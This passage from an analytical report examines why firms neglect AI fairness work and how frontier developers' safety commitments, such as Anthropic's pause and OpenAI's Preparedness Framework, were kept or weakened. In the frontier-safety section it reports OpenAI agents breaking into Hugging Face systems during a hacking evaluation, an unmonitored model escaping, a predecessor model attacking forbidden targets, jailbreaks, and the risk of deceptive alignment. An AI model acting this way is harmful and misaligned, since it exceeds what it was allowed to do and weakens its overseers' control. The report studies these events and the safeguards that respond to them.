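In the first row, the same busy people do both jobs. The new fines lead them to spend more effort on security, and their fairness effort falls by two-thirds even though the reward for fairness work hasn't changed. In the second row, each task has its own staff and budget, so the fines don't affect fairness. In the third, the tasks share some groundwork. For example, the team has to list all its AI systems before it can secure them, and it can use the same list to identify which ones to test for bias.

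In the model, neglect comes instead from a low *b*, the reward for fairness. Suppose the tasks are independent and *b* is only 0.13. The team's fairness effort is then 0.13 at any level of *a*, and an outsider who measured it once could not distinguish this team from the overstretched one in the first row. But cutting the reward for security back to 0.6 would restore the overstretched team's fairness effort to 0.40 and do nothing for the neglectful team's. A higher reward for fairness would raise fairness effort in both teams. In the overstretched team, raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.8 brings fairness effort back to 0.40 with the security fines still in place, though security effort falls from 0.93 to 0.80.

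Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A separate fairness team would move a firm from the first row towards the second, but the firm could lose the shared groundwork described in the third row. Unlike a single worker, a firm can hire more people, so the tasks probably compete less in a large company than in a start-up.

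### Who competes with fairness for staff and money?

Many firms give the same people responsibility for several values. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), a survey by an association of privacy professionals, organisations listed the departments that had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance or were going to. They named privacy most often (57%), followed by legal (55%) and security (53%), while 35% named ethics. Staff are also scarce. Only 10 of 671 organisations said they would need no more people for AI governance in the next 12 months.

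Security and privacy work could crowd out fairness under these conditions, but people who do the work mostly describe competition from other AI development. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 interview studies, surveys and workshops with people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers to the core model first, and both fairness and privacy reviewers have to work within deadlines that product teams set.

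*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) gives a similar account from interviews with 26 practitioners. Fairness often lost out to the model's effectiveness, strict delivery dates and software features. Eleven practitioners used ordinary performance measures as a stand-in for fairness, and only three reported explicit fairness metrics. A model can score well on average and still fail a small group, so ordinary performance measures could easily miss unfairness.

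Many of the studies in the review treat responsible AI as one subject that includes privacy, so they may miss competition between privacy and fairness. But in four of the papers, practitioners ranked the values. Privacy came first in all four, while fairness ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two, so people can evidently prioritize privacy without ranking fairness last.

Fairness work doesn't depend entirely on outside rewards either. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports that engineers who build recommendation systems at large technology companies found it somewhat stressful to combine fairness with their daily tasks, but most thought it a necessary part of the job. One called it "tiring but really rewarding". In the model, such people have a positive *b* even if nobody pays them for fairness, which helps explain why some of this work survives without enforcement.

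The best data on change over time come from a survey in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report from HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University. Business leaders reported which AI risks their firms considered relevant and which they were actively reducing.

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 → 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% → 74% | 55% → 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% → 72% | 53% → 61% |
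| Personal privacy | 60% → 54% | 46% → 44% |
| Explainability | 40% → 36% | 26% → 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% → 30% | 29% → 22% |
| Environmental impact | 16% → 14% | 4% → 6% |

Mitigation of fairness risks fell by seven points, the largest drop for any risk in the survey, while mitigation of cybersecurity risks rose by eight. Security work may have crowded out fairness work, but work on inaccuracy rose twice as much as work on security and is at least as likely an explanation. Mitigation of privacy risks also fell slightly.

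Part of the fall also came from firms that no longer considered fairness relevant to them. Assuming firms act only on risks they consider relevant, 85% of those that considered fairness relevant acted on it in 2024, and 73% did in 2025. If that rate had stayed at 85%, the share of all firms acting on fairness would still have fallen to about 26%, so firms that stopped considering it relevant account for roughly half of the drop.

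McKinsey, which ran the survey with Stanford, reports about 500 respondents in the later round (*State of AI trust in 2026*, 2026). With that many, a seven-point fall is probably more than chance. But crowding out requires that the firms that did more about security were the ones that did less about fairness, and the published shares can't show this because they are totals for each year.

Privacy departments are also unlikely to be crowding out fairness work because many expect budget cuts themselves. In January 2026 ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, published a survey of more than 1,800 people who work on privacy. Half expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months, and 22% expected a larger one. Two years earlier, the average privacy budget had risen from about $1.6 million to $1.75 million, according to IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024*. Deng and colleagues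 found that fairness testing was becoming more established at around the same time. Privacy and fairness thus seem to have grown together and then weakened together, although the surveys covered different people. If privacy were crowding out fairness, they should have moved in opposite directions.

Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle than lack of money. In the Stanford survey, 59% of respondents blamed gaps in knowledge and training for slow progress on responsible AI, and 48% blamed tight budgets. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who wanted to use fairness software but did not understand the difference between its measures, and others who tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Cutting the security budget would do little for fairness at a firm where nobody understands fairness testing.

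### When a firm can't see the groups it should compare

A bias test compares groups, so the tester has to know which group each person belongs to. A firm that deletes ethnicity from its data can no longer check whether other inputs are acting as proxies for it.

American credit rules have created this problem for decades. Regulation B, from which the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026, has generally barred lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, except for home loans, where lenders have to record them. Deng and colleagues also list limits on demographic data among the constraints that practitioners in finance report. But the American restriction is meant to prevent discrimination more than to protect privacy. It keeps lenders from learning facts they might misuse, so one approach to fairness gets in the way of another.

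Lenders and regulators can estimate an applicant's race from name and address, but errors in the estimate hide part of any gap in approval rates. Take the lender whose address model approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 500 Black applicants, so that the Black approval rate was 0.70 times the white rate. Suppose the estimate assigns 100 randomly chosen people from each group to the other group.

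| Estimated group | Who is in it | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| White | 900 white and 100 Black applicants | 540 + 42 = 582 of 1,000 (58.2%) |
| Black | 400 Black and 100 white applicants | 168 + 60 = 228 of 500 (45.6%) |

The ratio now appears to be 0.78. The lender would still notice a problem but would underestimate it. If the gap were milder, the lender could miss it.

In Europe the conflict does involve privacy law. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. As a result, people who test for bias often lack the labels they need, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Age and gender are not special categories, though, so Article 9 doesn't excuse a European firm that has never compared its model's results for men and women.

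The EU's AI Act tries to resolve the conflict with an exception. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers must meet six conditions at once, as *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) explains. For example, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the task, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The deletion requirement is awkward for developers who keep retraining a model, because the bias may return after the data is gone.

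*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for providers that test recruitment software for bias. The provider has to say which forms of bias it is looking for, justify its need for real data, decide who may see the data, and keep the data separate from the system that screens applicants. It also has to make sure outside testers and cloud hosts meet the same standards. A large vendor can do this work, but a small one may decide not to test for ethnic bias at all.

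Penalties also favor privacy over fairness testing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that breaches of the GDPR or the AI Act can bring severe fines. An inspector could easily document that a firm collected ethnicity data, but a bias test that never took place leaves no record, so a lawyer can reduce the firm's risk by advising against collection. This is the strongest case for crowding out, because caution about privacy directly reduces work on fairness. The EU's 2026 amendments eased the restriction but did not require any firm to test for bias.

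Some privacy methods can also make a model less fair. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that nobody can identify a person from the finished model. This noise affects small groups more. An error of five people is 0.5% of a group of 1,000 but 10% of a group of 50.

Stanford HAI describes a 2025 experiment by Wasif and colleagues in which several hospitals trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two encryption-based methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. A firm could therefore protect both privacy and fairness if it paid for the extra computing power.

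These experiments can't explain much of the neglect of fairness inside ordinary firms. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners lack a basic understanding of differential privacy, and a technique that few people know how to use can't have displaced much fairness work.

### Where the same work helps both

Most of the safeguards the EU requires for sensitive data are ordinary privacy and security controls, such as replacing names with codes, limiting access and deleting records on time. A firm that already has them can test for ethnic bias more cheaply and with less legal risk. A good privacy department therefore makes bias testing easier, even though privacy rules can make it harder. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues for working on fairness and privacy together instead of treating them as opponents.

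Some evidence suggests that privacy teams do help with fairness. IAPP found that respondents were significantly more likely to feel able to comply with the AI Act, which covers bias as well as data protection, if the privacy department led AI governance, and 67% of those respondents were confident. Their confidence doesn't show that their firms comply, and firms with strong privacy departments may be better run in general. But if privacy staff routinely pushed other values aside, their firms probably wouldn't feel better prepared for a law that covers several.

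In December 2025, FRA, the EU's rights agency, published an interview study on high-risk AI. It found that providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many overlooked other rights. For example, a provider of software that assesses children's reading might not consider the right to education. The study is based on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*, and being aware of a risk doesn't mean a provider tests for it. Still, these providers were generally aware of fairness risks as well as privacy risks, and the rights they overlooked were ones not linked to a well-known AI problem.

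The AI inventories and robustness tests at Singapore's banks can serve fairness as well as security. At Rite Aid, by contrast, poor controls harmed both.

### Policies that change little

Firms can also appear to work on a value without doing so. Legal scholars call it symbolic compliance when a firm sets up policies, offices and review procedures that satisfy a law on paper but keeps making much the same decisions.

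Deng and colleagues trace the idea to Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up personnel departments and formal procedures to show that they were trying to comply. Courts then began to accept those structures as evidence of diligence, even where employers had not changed how they treated workers. That gave employers a reason to invest in the structures, which were cheaper than changing whom they hired and promoted. Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy.

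If privacy policies can be empty too, as Waldman found, then the fact that nearly every Australian licensee has one is weaker evidence that those firms protected their customers well. Part of privacy's lead over fairness may be in written policies rather than in protection.

Research on AI contains clear examples of symbolic compliance. Deng and colleagues report that firms in finance, hiring and healthcare often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff who knew how to do it. A 2023 study in their review found that some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. The New York City audit that relied on random numbers is another example.

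Formal structures can still help. McKinsey's respondents rated their firms on a four-point scale of maturity in responsible AI. Firms that gave clear ownership to a dedicated AI governance role or an audit and ethics team averaged 2.6, and those with no accountable department averaged 1.8. These are self-ratings, and larger firms may be better at both assigning ownership and responsible AI. But a written rule and a named owner strengthen the case of an employee who wants to delay a launch. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask how a firm acted on the risks it found, which is harder to fake than a completed template.

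Symbolic compliance can also crowd out fairness work, independently of security and privacy. A fairness team that spends its week filling in forms about fairness has less time to test models.

### Six other explanations for uneven enforcement

If crowding out explains little, there must be another reason why some commitments are kept more reliably than others. Each of the usual explanations fits only some of the cases.

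| Explanation | A case it fits | A case it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Older binding law | Privacy and security policies at Australian and British firms | US lending, where a statute of 1974 did not save the effects test |
| Measurable standards | Labels on AI-generated images | New York City's bias audits, which have an exact formula but little enforcement |
| A dedicated authority | Europe's data protection regulators | The EEOC, which withdrew its own guidance on hiring software |
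| Identifiable victims | The Greek fine that followed one woman's complaint about Clearview | Italy's case over ChatGPT's training data, which didn't depend on proof of anyone's loss |
| The firm's own interest | Explainability at Singapore's banks | Fairness assessments at the same banks, which can cost them profitable business |
| Political change | The repeal of the effects test | The gaps in Australian firms' fairness policies in 2023 |

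Controls inside firms work best when backed by both older law and measurable standards, as with the privacy policies of Australian and British firms. The results of the White House promises also fit this pattern, since companies did best on marking AI-generated content, which had a common technical standard.

The authority matters more for penalties, because even a precise rule achieves little without an agency able to enforce it, as in New York. Identifiable victims help by bringing cases to the agency's attention.

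Where no authority monitors a firm, its own interest is the best predictor of which commitments it keeps, as Google's choice of which promises to delete suggests. Self-interest would also predict good protection of model weights, since theft harms the developer. That commitment came last in the White House scores, but those measured only what companies published.

The most recent fall in fairness work in the Stanford survey coincided with political changes that might explain it. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) describes how, from late 2024, governments in the United States and Britain removed incentives for diversity and inclusion work or began to discourage it, while technology companies cut or renamed their responsible AI programmes. Renaming could make the fall look larger than it was, because a firm that now calls its bias tests "quality checks" might tell a survey that it no longer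 works on fairness. Those tests could then be counted under inaccuracy, the risk that gained most.

The explanations also affect one another. A new administration can repeal a rule more easily if firms gain nothing from it, and a regulator can enforce a duty more easily if it can measure compliance. Crowding out is clearly a factor only for tests in Europe that need special categories of data. It might contribute elsewhere, particularly in small firms where one person covers everything, but none of the evidence isolates its effect.

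### What data would settle the question?

To test for crowding out, researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years and record the hours each spent on security, privacy and fairness, how many models it tested for bias and how many it changed as a result. Little such data exists. Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

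The best time to measure crowding out is when pressure rises on security alone. Suppose a new cybersecurity rule applies to 100 banks but not to 100 similar ones. Before the rule, both groups tested 60% of their important models for bias. A year later, the banks under the rule test 45% and the others test 50%. The ten-point fall at the banks without the rule must have another cause, such as politics or tight budgets. The additional five-point fall at the banks under the rule would be evidence of crowding out. If both groups had fallen equally, neglect or a common cause would be more likely. If the banks under the rule had tested more than the others, the benefits of shared groundwork would appear to outweigh any crowding out.

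Several real changes could serve in place of the invented rule:

- Singapore's taskforce on frontier AI threats, set up in 2026, works with banks. MAS could compare fairness assessments at banks and insurers before and after it began, allowing for other differences between the two industries.
- The EU now lets more firms use sensitive data to look for bias. If tests for ethnic bias become more common while tests for gender bias do not, privacy law was a real barrier. If neither increases, firms were using the law as an excuse or had no interest in testing.
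- American lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over home loans, but no longer under the federal credit rule over car loans. If they stop testing only their car-loan models, the loss of legal liability is the likeliest reason. If they stop testing both, the political climate is a better explanation.

McKinsey could start by breaking down its existing fairness answers by region, as it already does for overall maturity. This would show whether the fall from 29% to 22% was concentrated in North America, as we would expect if the political explanation is right. If some firms answered in both years, McKinsey could also check whether those that increased their security work were the ones that dropped fairness.

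## Which frontier-safety commitments have held, and which were weakened?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to test their models and to publish how they handle severe risks. They have been less firm about stopping when they can't reduce a risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors continued. OpenAI kept a similar rule, with an exception if a rival releases something riskier, and it delayed a model in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Developers strengthened some security promises and weakened others.

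### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen organisations signed the first version of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit in early 2025. In such a framework, a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The signers also made the following commitments.

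- Assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- Set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them.
- State how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will secure the weights of unreleased models.
- In the extreme, do not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.
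- Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to this work.
- Publish how they carry it out, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

The fourth promise is the most likely to make a company give up a product, but the company controls most of what would trigger it: it chooses the threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The text also lets companies change their approach to any of these promises if they publish their reasons. A company could therefore drop the promise to stop, explain why, and argue that it still follows the Seoul commitments. The last promise is even weaker, because a company that involves no outsiders can keep it by disclosing that fact.

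The signers also reaffirmed most of what leading developers had promised the White House in 2023. The 2023 heading on research into societal risks named bias, discrimination and privacy, but the Seoul version mentions only "societal risks". The signers retained the social-benefit promise to build systems that help with the world's greatest challenges.

### Who published a framework?

The three best-known developers had published their frontier safety policies before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities and had proposed such policies in 2023, found nine more by March 2025. It noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. In December 2025, METR still counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

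The nine newcomers appeared around the Seoul deadline and the count then stopped growing, which suggests the deadline mattered. But the figures don't give a compliance rate, because the UK government had added more signatories to the list by February 2025.

METR looked in each framework for elements including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, and accountability. The leading developers have since revised their frameworks, some several times.

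| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), then four updates up to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025), with another revision announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2.0 and 3.0 (February and September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

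The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same idea, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

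Version 3.0 split Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into what the company plans to do regardless of what others do, and recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this wording.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on advanced models. Suppose the careful developer's models carry one unit of risk and those of its two rivals carry four each, for a total of nine. If it pauses and its customers and researchers move to the rivals, raising each to five, the total becomes ten. But if the rivals carry on as before, the total falls to eight. The argument therefore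 depends on how much a pause would speed up the others or make them more reckless, and Anthropic's introduction to the policy doesn't estimate either effect. In it, Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, which depend on its competitors.

| Are rivals close behind? | Do they all have strong safeguards? | What Anthropic promises |
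|---|---|---|
| Clearly not | Irrelevant | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Yes | Clearly yes | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Yes, or unclear | No, or unclear | No duty to delay |

A promise to pause would hurt Anthropic's business most in the last row's scenario, because a rival with weaker safeguards could take the market. This scenario may also be the most common, since Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Even in that case, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve the risk report.

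These promises also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research. A model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon without triggering any duty to delay. For that danger, Anthropic promises to extend its existing safeguards to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's own figures, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the test is the overall pace. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help and AI kept it at ninefold, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed,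 even though AI had doubled the pace compared with a world without it.

Earlier versions also had a lower threshold, which a model would cross by fully automating entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0, which dropped the threshold. Anthropic did not use its finding to avoid further risk assessment, although the timing looks convenient. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, as it had promised with the previous model, and the new policy requires a similar analysis for all deployed models.

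Critics argue that a promise to pause matters most when other developers won't pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now see little value in any developer's safety promises. Thezvi thinks a press summary saying Anthropic had retreated under competitive pressure left a lot out but wasn't wrong. The critics' objection is strong because competition was already part of the business in 2023, and people who trusted Anthropic for its promise to pause could reasonably have expected the company to keep it despite competition.

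### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent. It now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its deployed models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. In each report, it must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge significant risks even if competitors' models pose them too. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

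Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anyone can check the goals against the published list, but they don't prevent the company from releasing a model it has failed to make safe.

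Outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They get a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, though the results may stay private.

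The July 2026 update loosened one control and tightened another. Anthropic must now show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, a change it attributed to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. In return, it must say so whenever it removes something from the public version.

### OpenAI's exception for riskier rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates models on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model is rated "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

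The April 2025 version added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the dangers had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

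The third condition makes sense if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, even though weaker safeguards normally mean more risk. If a rival's unprotected model finds software flaws for anyone who asks, OpenAI's refusal to do so may protect few people. Anthropic relies on much the same reasoning, but its duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about its competitors, whereas OpenAI's rule applies by default until the company announces an exception. OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its announcements about its 2026 model Astra.

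The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks. In the first version, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests would have been rated Critical. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI returned to a related subject in May 2026, when it included a heading on harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets new legal requirements.

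### The Astra delay

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, just after OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in happened during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills.

- *After the incident:* OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.
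- *7 August:* It announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- *28 August:* It restarted the large training run under new rules.
- *1 September:* It gave Astra the Critical rating, its first, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- *3 September:* It released the model.

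OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the extra monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. Under the new rules, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

The safeguards also seem to have improved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

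The model still failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyberattack requests, leaving other safeguards to stop them. OpenAI did not say what failure rate would have prevented Astra's release, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions, had already criticised this vagueness about how much assurance OpenAI needed. It also pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. OpenAI did much of that work only when it had a model that might need it.

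It is hard to say how much of the delay the framework caused. The first pause followed the break-in, which would probably have led any company to stop and check its systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the incident. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence of the framework's effect, because OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) ties them to the Critical threshold. The promise to stop therefore seems to have had some force for about four weeks.

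OpenAI's rule on minimising risks during development did not yet apply when the incident happened, because no OpenAI model had a Critical rating. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, and TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

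### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly expanded its framework. The first version covered four areas of danger: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. On the same day, Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

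Version 3.1 (April 2026) added more capability levels and a governance section. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind says on its website that it will involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", a promise that, as with the Seoul text, a company can keep without ever inviting anyone.

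### Were security promises narrowed too?

Anthropic narrowed its security promises twice. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect models at its ASL-2 level against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their answers. Anthropic said these models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

The second change, in May 2025, concerned ASL-3, the next level up. The threats Anthropic promised to guard against already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unprotected model through a "universal jailbreak", one that works on almost any question, than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

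That is reasonable as a comparison of probabilities. But Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after finding it, whereas a thief who has copied the weights can keep using them. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul promise to invest in safeguards against insiders, although Anthropic could exclude the most skilled insiders from its commitment and still guard against the others.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights in August. Security commitments therefore did not automatically hold better than the others. Theft of a model directly harms its developer, but extra protection also slows the developer's researchers, and OpenAI's improvements came after a damaging failure.

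### Staff, computing power and access for outsiders

Promises to commit resources are hard to check because companies rarely say how much would fulfill them. Axios reports that OpenAI is devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept such a promise unless it includes an amount and a date.

Staff changes are easier to see but can be hard to interpret. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. Both sides agree that senior staff in different groups now lead the work on biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

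Spreading the work out could help, because the people who assess risks would work closer to those who build the models. It could also leave nobody with the standing to object to a release as a whole. OpenAI had previously dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Those closures make the second possibility harder to dismiss, although a company can close a team and continue its work. The Astra delay came after the reported reorganisation.

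Promises to let governments test models before release have had problems from the start. Four leading developers made this promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access. Some of the three may not have released a suitable model in that time. The Seoul text a month later did not make access any more definite. Under it, companies should consider results from outside testers and governments "as appropriate".

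Independent scorecards can compare what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* checks the company's published information item by item. For example, it notes that OpenAI describes some ways of acquiring training data but leaves the exact methods unclear. The same approach could establish whether a developer published its safety tests on time, but not whether it stopped at its own threshold, because that requires access to internal decisions.

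### Broken or revised?

A company breaks a commitment by acting against it while it is in force, and revises it by first changing the text through a procedure announced in advance. Anthropic did both in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the limit to six months.

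The extension is the strongest case for the developers' argument that frameworks should be flexible. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, so keeping the old rule might have made the results worse. It also found that fixed lists of security controls became outdated. Nobody had run a policy like this before 2023, so some of the first guesses were bound to be wrong. OpenAI (2023) likewise called its framework a "living document" on the first page.

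The argument is weaker for the pause. Anthropic changed that commitment because it revised its forecast of what competitors would do, not because it found that the dangers were smaller than it had thought or that pausing was technically impossible. The company followed the policy's own rules by publishing the new text and its reasons, so calling the change a broken promise overstates the case. But the freedom to revise also means that the original pause was never as firm as it sounded. Because Anthropic could remove the duty before it became hard to keep, it had promised little more than to explain its decisions.

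The table sets the wording of the Seoul commitments against what the three developers had done by late 2026.

| Type of commitment | Original wording | Status in late 2026 | Was the change announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | "across the AI lifecycle" | Kept; Anthropic tests less often than it first promised, and OpenAI has extended its checks during training | Yes |
| Set thresholds | Risks that "would be deemed intolerable" | Kept, but OpenAI dropped persuasion and Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automated research | Yes |
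| State mitigations | "Articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" | Kept; Anthropic replaced lists of future controls with general arguments for safety | Yes |
| Stop if risks stay too high | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Weakened: conditional on competitors at Anthropic, subject to an exception at OpenAI, which nevertheless delayed Astra | Yes, with reasons |
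| Secure model weights | "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" | Narrowed at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, strengthened at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2026 | Yes |
| Provide resources | "sufficient resources" | Impossible to verify; OpenAI reorganised its work on catastrophic risks | The press reported it first, and OpenAI disputes part of the account |
| Publish a framework | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Kept by all three | No change to announce |
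| Accept outside scrutiny | "how, if at all, external actors" are involved | Weak from the start; Anthropic added rules for outside review but rarely has to use them | Yes |

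## What does this record predict for frontier safety now that some promises are law?

Developers can still rewrite their safety frameworks, but laws in California and the European Union now penalize them for breaking some of their promises. If the record of other AI principles is a guide, these laws will do most to get developers to publish safety tests and report incidents. They will probably do little to enforce promises to stop developing a dangerous model, because the laws mostly let each developer decide when it has to stop.

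### What binds developers now

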